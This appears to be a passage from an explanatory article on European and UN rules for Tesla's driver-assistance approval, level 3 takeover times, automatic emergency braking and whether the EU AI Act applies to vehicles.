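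Popa also describes two crashes in the United States in October 2025. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance switched on had stopped in a motorway lane, and another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla withheld the account of events and the software version from the public reports, so readers cannot tell from them why the cars stopped. RDW maintains that the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable. If that is right, these crashes and any good results from American roads are equally weak evidence about the European system. ETSC also cites a June 2026 Reuters report that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators.

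Governments have argued mostly about speed. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla used to let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the limit and has now reduced this to 10%. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 55 m to stop from the limit, 67 m from 10% above it and 124 m from 50% above it, so the change removes most of the extra danger. However, the original Regulation 171 does not let drivers set a default speed above the limit, so even 10% may need an exemption.

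Sweden indicated in June that it might oppose approval because of how the system handles speed limits. Just Auto reports that Estonia had similar worries but approved the system because drivers remain responsible, and that Denmark's road authority held drivers fully responsible for their speed. Holding drivers responsible settles who is to blame, but the 2017 experiment by Walch and colleagues suggests that it does not reliably prevent mistakes.

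Opinion has since moved in Tesla's favour. Germany's transport minister backed EU approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Finland, which had raised concerns, recognised the Dutch approval in November. France had been among the strongest critics, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then, Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring and reduced the speed setting.

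The EU has postponed the meeting twice, and the vote could now take place on 15 December 2026. Approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Nearly a dozen countries have approved the system nationally, but most are small, so the French and German votes are important. Claims Journal reports that the national approvals will lapse if the committee rejects the system. The European Commission still wants safety changes before any approval, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

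### Ten seconds to take over

In a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may not be looking at the road, so the rules allow more time. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where UNECE says the system is "in primary control of the vehicle". If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the system keeps driving and may not begin its fallback stop until at least 10 seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

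Ten seconds is enough for most people to regain control, but some need longer to understand the traffic. In Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, most of the drivers who had been playing Tetris had taken over by then, but the slower ones needed 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror. A driver who takes over within the limit may be able to follow the lane safely but not yet be ready to leave it.

When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if nobody responds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 m in 10 seconds. Braking in the fallback stop should normally not exceed 4 m/s², which adds at least 96 m, so the request has to come at least 374 m before the motorway ends. That is more than four times the 90 m detection range that Regulation 157 requires at this speed, so the system needs a map or other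 advance information.

The 10-second takeover period does not apply to a sudden risk of collision. The system has to brake or swerve by itself, because the vehicle would hit an obstacle 120 m ahead long before the 10 seconds were up.

On 24 June 2026, UN bodies adopted two sets of broader rules for automated driving, one for each of two UN agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which most of Europe and Japan apply, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States and China, provides common technical requirements for countries to build into their own laws.

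GlobalAutoRegs lists a new UN regulation under the first agreement, a global technical regulation under the second, and 92 amendments to make existing rules fit automated vehicles. Drafters of the new UN regulation, number 185, were still changing its requirements for fallback and data recording shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Like the 02 series, it cannot take effect before late December, so Regulation 157 is still the one to consult for takeover times.

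### Emergency braking needs no permission

Regulation 171 requires automatic emergency braking. UN Regulation 152 covers this braking in cars and vans, and UN Regulation 131 covers it in heavier vehicles. Neither of these two gives the driver a chance to approve the braking.

Under Regulation 152, an emergency braking system should warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes, but the warning may come as braking starts if the system can't foresee the collision that early. Even an alert driver needs about 1.5 seconds to respond, so the warning gives notice but no real chance to veto the braking, although the driver can interrupt it once it has begun. The system must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and, in good conditions, avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h. In the EU, all new cars have needed emergency braking for vehicles ahead since July 2024,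 and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

The United States set a more demanding target in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. The version issued in 2024 gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes but not hard enough.

The difference in speed affects whether the driver or the car makes the decision. Up to roughly 45 km/h, a car can leave the driver time to steer and still stop before impact, and the UN figure is below that speed. At 80 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² has to start 1.6 seconds before impact, while the driver could still swerve until about 0.9 seconds before. To meet the American standard, the car therefore has to brake while the driver could still swerve. This should prevent more crashes, but drivers who were about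 to steer will sometimes find the braking unnecessary.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but neither provision applies directly to a car's driving system. Article 2 exempts AI in vehicles from most of the Act and leaves it to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The right to an explanation covers decisions about people in areas such as employment and credit, not driving decisions such as braking.

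The Act can still influence vehicles indirectly. When the EU writes new vehicle rules on AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Oversight under the Act means that a person can understand, monitor and stop a system as far as circumstances allow. Even if the EU copied this requirement into vehicle law, a car would not need human approval before every manoeuvre.
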